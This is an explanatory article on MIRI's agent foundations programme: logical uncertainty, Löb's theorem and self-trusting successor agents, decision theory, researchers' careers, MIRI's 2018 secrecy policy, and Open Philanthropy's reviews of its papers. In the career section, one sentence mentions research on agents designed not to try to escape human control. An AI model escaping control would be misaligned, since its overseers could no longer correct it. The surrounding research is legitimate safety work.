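# University affiliation and peer review as a route for MIRI's agent foundations theorists

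## MIRI's theory programme and what a university post provides

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, concerned with the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. From 2013 it ran agent foundations, a mathematical research programme on how an idealized agent should reason, make decisions, and trust itself or the successors it builds. The programme's team left in June 2024 to work independently (MIRI, 2024). MIRI is not part of a university, and its theorists released much of their work as preprints and forum posts. Some later took university posts, including at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which the computer scientist Stuart Russell has led at the University of California, Berkeley since 2016. Some of the work also went to academic referees. It is an open question whether the university posts or the refereeing improved the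 research or won it more academic readers.

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that later funded it, the institute spent several years mainly writing for the public, influencing intellectuals and co-hosting a conference. In early 2013 it renamed itself MIRI and turned to full-time technical research. MIRI (2013) described the change as less outreach and more "Friendly AI math research". "Friendly AI" was its term at the time for AI that serves human interests. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the institute published roughly as much of this research in that year as in all earlier years combined.

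The programme's founding document is *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a report by two MIRI researchers, Soares and Fallenstein (2014). MIRI gave the report this title in 2016 for a Springer anthology, to distinguish the agenda from a second one, according to an update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). Soares and Fallenstein argued by analogy with chess. Nobody can build the full tree of possible chess games, but a programmer who lacks the idea of such a tree has little reason to trust a shortcut through it. They wanted a similar idealized account of general reasoning before anyone had to rely on a machine more capable than its makers.

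They also chose their problems partly for being "uncrowded". They thought program verification, the mathematical checking of software, was crucial, but left it off the list because an active community already worked on it. A problem that few people study will also have few qualified referees, so this choice of problems probably caused some of MIRI's later difficulty with academic review.

### Logical uncertainty

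Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but that nobody has yet computed or proved. For example, the definition of π determines its 10^100-th decimal digit, but nobody has computed it, and a sensible person with no way to calculate it would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 10%. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) contrasts this with uncertainty about an unseen coin toss. Thinking longer can reveal the digit, but one has to observe the coin to learn how it landed.

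Standard probability theory rules out the 10% answer. Under its laws, if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "the digit is a 7" is a mathematical truth, and every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain of the digit without calculating it. The assumption that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs is called logical omniscience.

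An obvious fix is to suspend the law until the reasoner has found a proof of the implication. Garrabrant and colleagues reply that this leaves open what the probabilities should be in the meantime, a question their logical inductor addresses. The statistician I. J. Good recognized the problem in 1950, and the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a weaker standard of consistency for limited reasoners in 1967. Logicians and philosophers had written about the subject well before MIRI took it up, so there were already possible referees for papers on it.

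### Self-trust and Löb's theorem

*An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*, lecture notes by MIRI researcher Patrick LaVictoire, describes a program called Deep Thought 1.0 that takes an action only when it can prove that the action has good consequences. One available action is to build a better reasoner, Deep Thought 2.0. The older program cannot work out in advance everything the newer one will do, because the newer one is better at deduction. It therefore needs a general guarantee that whatever Deep Thought 2.0 proves is true.

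A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 stands in the way. It applies to formal systems strong enough to describe their own proofs, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic. If such a system proves "if P is provable, then P", it proves P. If P is "2 + 2 = 5", which the system can refute, then "if P is provable, then P" is equivalent to "2 + 2 = 5 is not provable". By Löb's theorem, a system that proves this about itself also proves that 2 + 2 = 5.

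Suppose that Deep Thought 2.0 can prove everything Deep Thought 1.0 can, and more. To certify its successor, Deep Thought 1.0 would have to prove, for every statement P, that P is true if Deep Thought 2.0 proves it. Since Deep Thought 2.0 can prove everything Deep Thought 1.0 can, Deep Thought 1.0 would also prove "if I can prove P, then P" for every P. By Löb's theorem, it would then prove every P, true or false. A reliable program therefore cannot certify such a successor. MIRI's researchers called this the Löbian obstacle.

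Readers of the notes soon pointed out that real AI systems do not act only on formal proofs. LaVictoire answered that formal systems are the easiest case to analyse, and that a version of Löb's theorem also holds for proof searches of limited length. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that the results might look like artifacts of formal logic, but pointed to work in which similar obstacles appear in early systems of probabilistic logic. Neither reply establishes that the obstacle matters for a system that learns from data, and a referee in logic could confirm the theorems without having a view on that question.

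### Decisions by agents that others can predict

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the players are two copies of one deterministic program and cannot affect each other. A player using standard causal reasoning treats the other's choice as fixed and defects. But the copies must act alike, so they either both cooperate or both defect, and cooperating is better for both.

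The case is hard to generalize. Soares and Fallenstein asked what counts as a copy, since the other player might run the same algorithm in a different programming language, or match the first one's choices only 98% of the time. The underlying problem concerns counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened otherwise. A deterministic program has exactly one output, so it is unclear what it means to ask what would follow if it had produced another. The problem matters in practice because people and machines often act on imperfect predictions of what an agent will do. Philosophers have long written on decision theory, so this part of the programme had an established set of academic critics.

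### How the work reached readers

The 2014 agenda cites blog posts, MIRI's own reports, preprints, a workshop paper, conference proceedings and journal articles. The checks on these publications differ a good deal.

| Form | Who checks it before it appears | What usually follows |
|---|---|---|
| Forum post | Nobody, unless the author asks | Readers comment and vote, sometimes within hours |
| MIRI technical report | Colleagues, informally | Readers write in or discuss it on a forum |
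| Preprint on arXiv, a public repository | Moderators, who screen for subject and basic scholarly form but do not check proofs | The author can post corrected versions |
| Workshop paper | A few referees, often lightly | A talk to specialists |
| Refereed conference paper | Several referees, working to a deadline and a page limit | One decision, often after a short written reply from the author |
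| Journal article | An editor and usually two or three referees | Rounds of revision, over months or years |

Forum readers quickly improved the exposition of LaVictoire's notes, which MIRI issued as a technical report. MIRI's *New report* (2015) invited readers to discuss the notes online. On LessWrong, a forum where many MIRI researchers posted, one reader had spent fifteen minutes stuck on a step in the section on Löb's theorem. Other readers supplied the missing reasoning, and LaVictoire agreed to add a sentence. He also promised more motivation after another reader asked why AI systems should correspond to formal systems at all. But nobody on a forum has to read to the end or check a proof, and no editor can hold a paper back until its author has dealt with an objection.

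MIRI used refereed outlets from early on. *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) lists four papers aimed at journals, two of them already in print, and four chapters in a peer-reviewed Springer book. These covered strategy and exposition rather than the mathematics. In 2016 MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five technical results from the previous eighteen months that it considered particularly noteworthy. One had appeared in refereed conference proceedings, two were arXiv preprints, one was an unfinished draft, and nobody had yet written up the fifth. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that leaned towards newer MIRI staff, so the five are not a fair sample of MIRI's output.

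An author seeking peer review must also choose which discipline's referees to ask. Computer scientists value their leading conferences because the field moves fast and conference decisions come within months. The best conferences reject most submissions, so hiring committees treat an acceptance as a sign of quality. Logicians and philosophers give more weight to journals, which allow more time for review. A referee may need weeks to check a long proof, and a philosophical argument often improves through objection and reply. A paper on logical uncertainty could reasonably be submitted to either a conference or a journal, but the conference version would probably have to omit most of its proofs or move them to an appendix that referees need not read.

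### What a university may add, and what it may cost

An affiliation is a formal tie to a university through a full-time or part-time post, doctoral study or a visiting position. Writing a paper with a professor does not count. The possible benefits and drawbacks of affiliation are hypotheses, and MIRI's history contains evidence both for and against several of them.

Of the things a university post provides, supervision has the most direct testimony in its favour. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, its technical advisers thought the work it reviewed was comparable to one to three years' output from "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student". They thought a supervised student would have produced substantially more in the same time. This is the funder's impression of a conversation with its advisers, not a measured comparison with actual students. If it is right, theorists who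 gained a supervisor or senior colleagues should have finished more or better papers afterwards.

A department also puts a theorist among people who know the earlier literature, the expected vocabulary and the journals that might take a paper. MIRI lacked much of this. Open Philanthropy found few people with the right background to judge its research, partly because the work does not always fall within an academic subfield. Yet academics did sometimes pay attention to MIRI's work without a university affiliation. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, reported in *Greetings from The Executive Director* that the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers had commented on a draft of the institute's first mathematical result within hours. Muehlhauser thought that mathematics got academics' attention faster than philosophy or forecasting did. If he was right, a paper's subject would matter more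 than its author's employer. But commenting on a draft is a much smaller commitment than writing a referee's report. And where a conference hides authors' names from referees, a university affiliation can help only indirectly, by changing how the paper is written.

A university post would probably also give a theorist access to students, since new ones arrive every year and some need a thesis problem. MIRI found recruits through workshops. It expected to hire two participants from its 2013 events and said it needed to attract more experienced ones. MIRI depended on donors, and its 2015 income fell slightly short of its $1.65 million spending. Nate Soares, its executive director by 2016, told Open Philanthropy that with $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves he would spend no additional time on fundraising. A university post can free a theorist from relying on a single nonprofit's donors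 for a salary, although many such posts run on temporary grants and many others come with teaching.

The main suspected drawback of a university post is pressure to work within an established field. Hiring committees, thesis examiners and referees tend to reward additions to a literature they know, while MIRI's agenda favoured problems that few others were studying. A theorist who moved might drop those problems or restate them to resemble more familiar ones. Restating them need not be a loss, since MIRI itself held that much of its research could go on without the Friendly AI label. Publication may also be slower, because a forum post is public the day its author finishes it and a journal article can take more than a year. A preprint removes most of that delay if the author is willing to post it before the referees report.

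The evidence on all of this is thin because there are few theorists and no control group of similar people whose circumstances stayed the same. The theorists also chose their own paths, so one who published more refereed papers after joining a university may have joined because they already wanted to write them.

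## Career records: who moved to a university and who did not

Of nine theorists who worked on agent foundations at MIRI, Andrew Critch is the only one whose public record shows a university job afterwards. He left for a research post at CHAI. Sam Eisenstat and Benya Fallenstein were still on MIRI's staff in May 2026, and Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski left in 2024 to work independently. The staff pages of MIRI and CHAI do not show where Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Vanessa Kosoy, Patrick LaVictoire and Jessica Taylor went.

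MIRI's staff biography page, *Our Team*, lists a background in mathematics or computer science for six of the nine. Critch's doctorate was also in mathematics, but he differs from the others because he later returned to work at the university where he had trained.

### Critch's appointment at CHAI

Critch finished his doctorate at UC Berkeley in May 2013 under the mathematician Bernd Sturmfels. His thesis was in algebraic statistics, which uses the geometry of polynomial equations to study statistical models. According to his website, he took leave that September from a postdoctoral post at the Mathematical Biosciences Institute in Ohio to build up the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley nonprofit that teaches decision-making and that he had helped to found. He then worked as a stock trader in New York before joining MIRI as a research fellow in 2015.

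CHAI opened in August 2016, and Open Philanthropy awarded it $5.6 million that month, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. Critch took leave from MIRI to help launch CHAI. He also launched the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that handles operations for research groups. MIRI congratulated him in its *March 2018 Newsletter* on becoming CHAI's first research scientist and said he would continue to work with the MIRI team.

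Critch himself dates the CHAI post from 2017, the year his MIRI fellowship ended. He may have worked at CHAI while still on leave and accepted a formal appointment later, which would reconcile the dates, but neither he nor MIRI explains the difference. The dates alone do not show which employer supported a paper he finished between early 2017 and March 2018.

He worked at CHAI full-time until 2021. By April 2022 he was there about one day a week, and that spring he was running a company, Encultured AI, full-time. As of September 2026, CHAI still lists him on its *Our People* page as a part-time research scientist who spends most of his time away from Berkeley. A comparison of his output in the two places would cover roughly four years of full-time university work and about two years at MIRI.

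The appointment is weaker evidence of academic acceptance than it may seem, because Critch had helped to set up the centre that hired him, and MIRI's biographies page lists its director, Stuart Russell, as an adviser. CHAI also lists Critch as a researcher and not as faculty, so his MIRI work did not win him a professorship. But according to CHAI, universities had offered him faculty and research positions in mathematics, mathematical biosciences and philosophy. CHAI does not date the offers. If they came before he joined the centre, he might have done well in academic publishing at whichever university he chose, and his record would be a poor guide to how a colleague without such offers would have done.

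Critch moved from MIRI to CHAI, which still relied on philanthropy although it was part of a university. Open Philanthropy funded both institutions, and the nonprofit that Critch founded employs Russell's executive assistant, who works inside CHAI.

CHAI's other appointments suggest who could have followed him. Each of the seven research fellows on its page either holds a doctorate or is a postdoctoral researcher. Among MIRI's theorists, Critch and Garrabrant had doctorates and Demski was completing one, while MIRI's biographies mention no doctoral study for Eisenstat, Fallenstein or Kosoy. Those three probably could not have taken the usual postdoctoral route without first going back to study. Their subject was less of an obstacle, at least at CHAI, where one of the fellows, Michael Cohen, has developed idealized designs for agents that would not try to escape human control.

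### MIRI's non-disclosure policy

In November 2018, eight months after announcing Critch's appointment, MIRI said it would keep most of its new results private. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, called the policy "nondisclosed-by-default". A result would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release it, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. The policy matters when comparing careers because, after 2018, a MIRI theorist could do a great deal of research and publish very little of it.

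Soares described MIRI's aim as "deconfusion", by which he meant finding concepts clear enough for people to think about a subject without talking nonsense. He could not predict what else such concepts might make possible. They might resemble interval arithmetic, which computes with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers. Interval arithmetic guards against rounding errors but does not make computers any faster, so MIRI could safely share a discovery of that kind with everyone. Or they might resemble probability theory, which researchers relied on to develop machine learning, even though a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about probability. In that case, publishing MIRI's ideas might help others build more powerful AI before anyone knew how to control it.

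Soares also had practical reasons. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time he wanted to spend on research, and he reported that MIRI's researchers tended to shy away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through. When the institute held closed retreats, where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside, participants said they could think more freely. But these participants knew what the retreats were for, and Soares did not compare the results of open and closed work.

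He acknowledged that MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers and persuade donors, and that it would receive less feedback from visitors and from researchers elsewhere. He hoped to offset some of the damage to recruitment but expected to bear the losses in feedback and funding in full. Referees provide outside criticism, so MIRI was knowingly giving up one of the main benefits that academic publication could have brought.

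Soares already thought that academic publication suited the work badly. He knew of no venue in AI for a paper whose contribution was to leave its authors a little less confused. Such a conclusion tends to sound obvious once stated, so it rarely looks impressive. He apologized that every MIRI paper he had written for academic publication explained poorly what had puzzled him in the first place. This is direct testimony from an author that writing for referees can keep the most important part of the research out of the paper. A referee might reply that if a conclusion sounds obvious, its author has to show why anyone needed it.

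The policy makes later publication lists hard to interpret. Soares said he had solved the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, which asks how an agent can trust the successors it builds. He promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually", but he was no longer putting much time into writing papers. Fallenstein had begun the forerunner of MIRI's newer, unpublished research about three years earlier. Soares did not expect to release the technical details any time soon, so the number of her public papers is not a reliable measure of how much she accomplished.

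Critch had left MIRI by then, so its policy of withholding results did not bind him. If he published more refereed papers at CHAI than his former colleagues did at MIRI over the same years, part of the difference, perhaps most of it, could come from that policy rather than from anything Berkeley gave him.

But secrecy cannot account for every gap in the record. Soares wrote that agent foundations research was continuing alongside the new projects, and he referred readers to *Embedded Agency*, a recent public write-up by Garrabrant and Demski about agents that are part of the world they reason about. It became Demski's best-known work. The two released it on MIRI's website and on forums in the same season that MIRI announced the policy, so at least some theorists could still publish when they and the institute wanted to.

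### The closure of the team in 2024

MIRI's leaders ended the agent foundations team because they doubted that this kind of work would produce significant results soon enough to matter. In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI explained that Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, had originally sponsored the team but grew increasingly pessimistic as AI advanced. MIRI praised the team's work, and its explanation did not mention the research's academic standing.

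Senior staff had considered changing the team's focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, meaning that MIRI would receive and administer the group's money. Neither plan would have placed the team in a university. MIRI decided to part ways with the team's members at the end of June and said that they would continue as independent researchers.

In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski wrote in August 2024 that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. The discussions that led to the closure had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and he had then spent more time applying for grants and looking for jobs. He had not yet secured any funding. People inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue roughly the same research, and he planned to do so, focusing mainly on the tiling problem.

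In the meantime, Demski had opened a Patreon account, through which supporters could make regular payments. He said he would much rather receive money from people who valued his work than keep justifying it in grant applications. Somebody promptly took the $500 tier, and forum readers urged him to add more expensive ones, although he did not expect Patreon to become his main source of income.

Demski also thought that MIRI's secrecy had been a mistake in some respects. Highly secret work had left him somewhat burned out, and he believed secrecy had slowed the research considerably because private work doesn't get the feedback that public work does. He hoped to write more on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and perhaps to write academic papers, if his next employer allowed it. In 2018, Soares had predicted that the policy would speed research up on the whole. Neither man measured the effect.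 Demski's judgment probably deserves more weight, because he had seen the policy in operation for years while Soares was making a forecast. However, Demski was writing shortly after losing his job, and some of his MIRI colleagues disagreed.

By 2026 Demski was working outside MIRI, but not at a university. In April, MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, described him as independent and gave his h-index as 9, meaning that nine of his papers had at least nine citations each. A separate MATS profile, *Abram Demski*, lists him as a research scientist at AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network.

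These arrangements brought him junior researchers, as a university post might have. Applicants to work with him through MATS must be able to read and write mathematical proofs. In spring 2026 AFFINE named him as a mentor for a month-long seminar near Prague, with food and accommodation paid for. Benson-Tilsen also mentored a 2024 fellow of PIBBSS, another research fellowship, according to Manifund's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment*, which describes him as "ex-MIRI". However, a mentor on a short programme has much less time to train someone in such a specialized subject than a doctoral supervisor, who works with a student for years and can expect a thesis and several papers at the end.

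Garrabrant is the closest comparison for Critch. He has a doctorate in mathematics from UCLA, the usual qualification for a postdoctoral post, and he led the work on logical induction, a well-known result. But he stayed at MIRI until the team closed. In September 2026, CHAI's page did not list him among its researchers and fellows, though he could have had a post at another university.

Eisenstat and Fallenstein still work at MIRI. As of May 2026, its *Team* page lists both under the job title "Research" without specifying their subjects. Fallenstein had been working on the newer, private research since about 2015, which may be why she kept her job when the agent foundations team closed. There is no comparable explanation for Eisenstat, whose biography describes work on logical uncertainty and decision theory. MIRI hired him from Google (MIRI 2017).

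### The records side by side

The "during" column includes unfinished doctoral study, even when the student had a full-time job at MIRI.

| Person | University tie before MIRI | University tie during MIRI | Position afterwards | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Critch | Doctorate in mathematics, UC Berkeley, 2013 | Helped launch CHAI while on leave from MIRI | Research scientist at CHAI, full-time 2017–2021, then part-time | Critch, 2022; CHAI, September 2026 |
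| Scott Garrabrant | Doctorate in mathematics, UCLA | None listed | Left in June 2024 to work independently | MIRI, 2024; MIRI, June 2024 |
| Abram Demski | Doctoral study in computer science, University of Southern California | Completing the doctorate | Independent; research scientist at AFFINE | MIRI, 2024; MATS, 2026 |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | Degree in mathematics, University of Chicago; doctoral study in logic, UC Berkeley | On leave from the doctorate | Left MIRI; later employer not listed | MIRI, 2024; Manifund, undated |
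| Sam Eisenstat | Studied pure mathematics, University of Waterloo | None listed | Still at MIRI | MIRI, 2024; MIRI, May 2026 |
| Benya Fallenstein | Bachelor's degree in mathematics, University of Vienna | None listed | Still at MIRI | MIRI, 2024; MIRI, May 2026 |
| Vanessa Kosoy | Bachelor's degree in mathematics, Tel Aviv University | None listed; research associate with an engineering job at a company | Not on MIRI's staff list | MIRI, 2024; MIRI, May 2026 |
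| Patrick LaVictoire | Not listed | Not listed | Not on MIRI's staff list | MIRI, May 2026 |
| Jessica Taylor | Not listed | Not listed | Not on MIRI's staff list | MIRI, May 2026 |

One theorist moved to a university, two stayed at MIRI and two left to work independently. It is unclear whether the other four took university posts, so the share who moved could be anywhere from one in nine to five in nine. Benson-Tilsen's case is especially uncertain because he had a doctoral place at Berkeley and might have returned to it.

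The table also makes the contrast between MIRI and academia less clear. Demski and Benson-Tilsen both had unfinished doctorates while they were on MIRI's full-time research staff. A supervisor or department could have influenced a paper either of them wrote in those years, even if the paper listed only MIRI as the affiliation.

These few cases show that the move was possible, but not how likely it was. Critch differed from the others in several ways. He had a doctorate and other academic offers, he helped found the centre that hired him, and he left before MIRI began to withhold its results. Comparing him with Garrabrant removes the difference in qualifications but not the other differences. Job titles also do not show whether the others applied for university posts, turned them down or never wanted them.

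Some academics worked with MIRI's theorists without joining its staff. The computer scientist Ramana Kumar wrote a paper with Fallenstein. Jan Leike, then a researcher in machine learning theory, wrote one with Taylor and Fallenstein, and the philosopher Ben Levinstein wrote one with Soares. Leike went on to co-lead a safety team at OpenAI, which he left in 2024, and Kumar was a mentor at the same 2026 seminar as Demski. These collaborations gave MIRI's theorists colleagues who knew the academic literature and its journals, and the theorists did not have to change employer. A refereed paper with a university co-author therefore does not by itself show what a university post would have added.

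## Commissioned reviews of MIRI papers, 2016–2017

While deciding whether to fund MIRI in 2016, Open Philanthropy asked computer scientists to review some of the institute's recent work. Conferences and journals usually keep referees' reports private, but Open Philanthropy published many of these reviews and MIRI published its replies. Together they provide a detailed record of what specialists thought of the agent foundations papers they were asked to read closely.

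MIRI chose the five results. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, partly to learn what one more recruit would add and partly to avoid older work on which Paul Christiano, one of its technical advisers, might have collaborated. The four advisers and their affiliations at the time were Christiano (UC Berkeley), Jacob Steinhardt (Stanford), Christopher Olah (Google Brain) and Dario Amodei (OpenAI). Two of the four advisers reviewed each of the four results that existed on paper.

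Open Philanthropy also recruited eight outside reviewers: seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Two outsiders read each paper except the one on theorem proving, which had only one because few people had the background to judge it. That accounts for only seven reviews, and Open Philanthropy does not explain the difference. No outsiders reviewed the fifth result, logical induction, because MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, heard a presentation of it and wrote reviews. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

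Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains five outside reviews and four by advisers. It leaves out the very mixed reviews of Vanessa Kosoy's unfinished draft on "optimal predictors". The outside reviewers answered questions about novelty, correctness, difficulty, significance and clarity, much as referees would, but they could not accept or reject a paper, and no editor required the authors to revise anything. The reviewing was not blind, since the forms linked to MIRI's own blog posts.

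### Reflection in a theorem prover

Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar's paper, *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, received the best reviews. HOL stands for higher-order logic, the formal language of a family of programs that check mathematical proofs. The paper concerns a practical form of the Löbian obstacle, in which a program should install a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is acceptable.

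In Fallenstein and Kumar's approach, each program is slightly weaker than the one that approved it. The approach uses inaccessible cardinals, infinite sizes so large that the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove they exist. A system that assumes n + 1 of them can show that any statement that follows from assuming n of them is true. A program that assumes n can therefore approve a successor that assumes n − 1, which can approve one that assumes n − 2, and so on. The designer can make the chain as long as they like but must fix its length in advance. Löb's theorem does not block this chain because no program in it has to certify a successor as strong as itself.

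Logicians already knew that some such layering was necessary, and an earlier project had used inaccessible cardinals for it. According to the outside reviewer, the advance was building the machinery in a general-purpose prover and recognizing its connection with self-updating software. As far as the reviewer knew, nobody had done this before. The reviewer called the paper "exceptionally well-written" and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. One of them could probably finish the implementation in well under a year, so the estimate mainly reflects how few people know both metamathematics and software engineering. The reviewer said universities could train a few such people a year but mostly taught more fashionable subjects.

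The reviewer also pointed out that much remained to be done. Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried their method on an actual self-updating program, and apparently had not built the working proof checker inside HOL that such a program would need. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed. He said that Kumar was leading a follow-up project, but that progress was slow because HOL itself needed further development.

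Both advisers who reviewed the paper doubted its relevance to AI safety. One thought it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, yet rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research because they expected AI systems to reason mainly by heuristics, with logic as an occasional tool. The other considered it about as promising as other safety proposals. The first adviser also suggested easier solutions, such as adding enough extra axioms for any chosen number of successors or letting a program improve only one module at a time. Soares replied that MIRI had tried modules and found they did not help. He said extra axioms worked in a sense, but he wanted to understand why self-trust failed, and a large finite amount of it would not explain that.

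This paper also has the clearest academic contribution. Soares said MIRI had selected it mainly for Kumar's work on theorem proving, and described Kumar as a major contributor to HOL. The outside reviewer thought the paper made good use of earlier research, especially because one of its authors had taken part in some of it. Referees for a specialist conference had already approved it. Any of these facts, or the subject itself, could help explain the good review. But evidently a MIRI theorist could collaborate with an expert in the field and produce work that an outside specialist admired, without taking a university post.

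### Inductive coherence

The next two papers, which MIRI intended as a pair, were about logical uncertainty. In MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016), Soares wrote that a good reasoner should be able to do two things before completing a calculation. It should notice logical relations, for example that a program cannot output both an odd and an even number, and assign the two outcomes probabilities that add up to at most 1. It should also notice frequencies, so that if 90% of similar claims have turned out true, it gives the next one a probability of about 90%. MIRI had found a separate method for each ability but could not combine them.

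*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) addressed logical relations. It started from coherence, the requirement that every theorem have probability 1 and that the probabilities of mutually exclusive sentences add. A coherent reasoner is logically omniscient, and no program can compute its probabilities. In 2012 Abram Demski had proposed a program that approaches coherent probabilities over time. But a program can do this and still assign a theorem any probability until it finds a proof, which makes its estimates useless to anyone who needs them before then.

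Inductive coherence puts conditions on the estimates along the way. Let Mₙ(φ) be the probability that a program M gives to a sentence φ at stage n, and let ⊥ be a contradiction. A sequence of sentences is "quickly computable" if some other program can list it, taking an amount of time for the nth sentence that grows no faster than a polynomial in n. M is inductively coherent if:

1. Mₙ(⊥) tends to 0.
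2. Mₙ(φₙ) settles on some value whenever the sequence φₙ is quickly computable and each sentence provably implies the next.
3. Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) tends to 1 whenever the three sequences are quickly computable and, for each n, one can prove that exactly one of the three sentences is true.

Under these conditions, if a fast program lists theorems φ₁, φ₂ and so on, M assigns them probabilities that approach 1, even when their proofs soon become far too long for M to find in time. Condition 3, applied to φₙ and two copies of ⊥, requires the three probabilities to approach a total of 1. By condition 1, the probabilities of the two contradictions tend to 0, so Mₙ(φₙ) tends to 1. Garrabrant and his co-authors showed that a modified version of Demski's program meets all three conditions and that its estimates eventually become coherent.

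Neither outside reviewer disputed the mathematics. One said that the theorems seemed correct and the paper was clearly written, while the other wanted the abstract to state the main result more precisely. An adviser found the paper considerably better written than the average paper they reviewed for conferences. The reviewer who had praised the clarity questioned the motivation, seeing no reason why someone making decisions with limited computing power should care about sequences in which each sentence implies the next. Such a decision-maker could not tell how close the current estimate was to its final value and had no obvious way to include prior beliefs. The reviewer also asked whether the estimates meant anything for sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute.

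The reviewer also objected that the running time was double-exponential in n. If stage n took exactly 2^(2^n) steps, stage 5 would take about four billion and stage 6 about eighteen billion billion. Inductive coherence guarantees that M will recognize a pattern by a certain stage, but it does not limit how long that stage takes. This looks like a serious fault in a theory of reasoning under limited computation. Soares replied that he was not looking for practical algorithms. Existing ideals of inductive reasoning cannot be computed at all, so he took "doubly exponential" to mean mainly "computable", which he considered progress. His answer is reasonable for a first theoretical result, but the reviewer had taken seriously the motivation in the paper's opening pages, which describe calculations that require too much computation to run.

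The reviewers also gave the kind of advice that referees normally give. One said that, as a journal referee, they would have asked for a comparison with 1960s research on learning a language from examples. The other mentioned uncited work on proof complexity and asked for natural examples in which the new program gave sensible probabilities and earlier ones did not. Soares agreed that the lack of examples was a weakness and gave one in his reply. Demski's original method gives probability zero to the axioms of arithmetic, because there are infinitely many of them and it treats them as independent, so it cannot reason from the assumption that they are all true. Including that explanation in the paper would have made its purpose clearer.

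### Predictions with unbounded delays

Scott Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor addressed frequencies in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (2016). They used online learning, a machine learning framework in which a program makes a series of predictions and can draw on the advice of many forecasters. Each prediction incurs a loss that depends on the outcome. The usual aim is low regret, which means a total loss not much greater than that of the best forecaster. In this paper the outcomes stand for the results of computations. Larger computations take longer to finish, so the program waits longer and longer to find out whether its predictions were right, with no upper limit on the delays.

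The paper gives an example where such delays defeat ordinary methods. Someone tosses a fair coin and uses the result to settle a long run of predictions, revealing it only at the end. The next toss settles a much longer run. Suppose one forecaster always predicts heads, one always predicts tails, and one always gives each side a 50% chance, which is the best anyone can do before the toss. If the first run is 1,000 heads and loss is measured by squared error, the heads forecaster loses nothing, while the even-odds forecaster loses 0.25 each time, or 250 in all. These totals look like overwhelming evidence for heads, although there has been only one toss. If the next toss comes up tails, its run will be long enough to put the tails forecaster ahead.

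The paper's algorithm, EvOp, avoids counting the same evidence repeatedly. To compare two forecasters, it picks a prediction on which they differ and waits for the outcome before picking another. In the coin example, it therefore counts each toss at most once. It scores every forecaster against every rival on these widely spaced predictions and follows the one whose worst score is smallest. The score includes a small adjustment in favour of the forecaster being scored, so a rival that takes longer to prove better needs stronger evidence.

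The main theorem applies when one of the forecasters is "Bayes-optimal", meaning that its predictions have the lowest possible expected loss given everything observed so far. EvOp's losses then converge to that forecaster's on the predictions it makes. The guarantee can take an extremely long time to have any effect. The researchers bounded the convergence time for finitely many forecasters, but remarked that calling the bound "weak" would be an understatement. They did not claim to have solved the original problem. The theorem concerns random outcomes, whereas the output of a computation is fixed, and they did not know of a satisfactory definition of a sequence that merely looks random to forecasters with limited computing power.

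#### The alleged faults in the proof

One outside reviewer checked the argument closely and concluded that "the validity of the results cannot be established". The main problems were in Lemma 7, the claim that a Bayes-optimal forecaster's worst score stays bounded. The proof treats the forecaster's successive comparisons with a rival as something like a series of fair bets. Each comparison may go either way, but on average the rival should gain no more than the proof allows.

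The reviewer objected that this requires averaging over what the forecaster knows at the moment of prediction. As written, the definitions also seemed to reveal whether the series of comparisons would continue, which depends on future outcomes. A bet that is fair given present knowledge may not be fair given some knowledge of the future. The proof also applied an inequality that holds only for a fixed number of comparisons to the number made so far, which is random. It assumed without proof that the comparisons formed a Markov chain, a random process in which the next step depends only on the current state. The same errors affected the next lemma.

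The reviewer did not claim that the theorem was false and thought that someone could probably repair the proof "with considerable effort". To handle the random number of comparisons, they suggested bounding the probability for each fixed number and then combining the bounds. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax". He reported that the authors had updated their preprint and that Taylor had written an errata note confirming that the definitions used only information available at the time and that the process was a Markov chain. The current preprint, in which Lemma 7 appears to have become Lemma 1, adds up bounds over fixed numbers of comparisons, as the reviewer recommended. In a footnote, the authors call one definition "somewhat ill-defined" and make it more precise.

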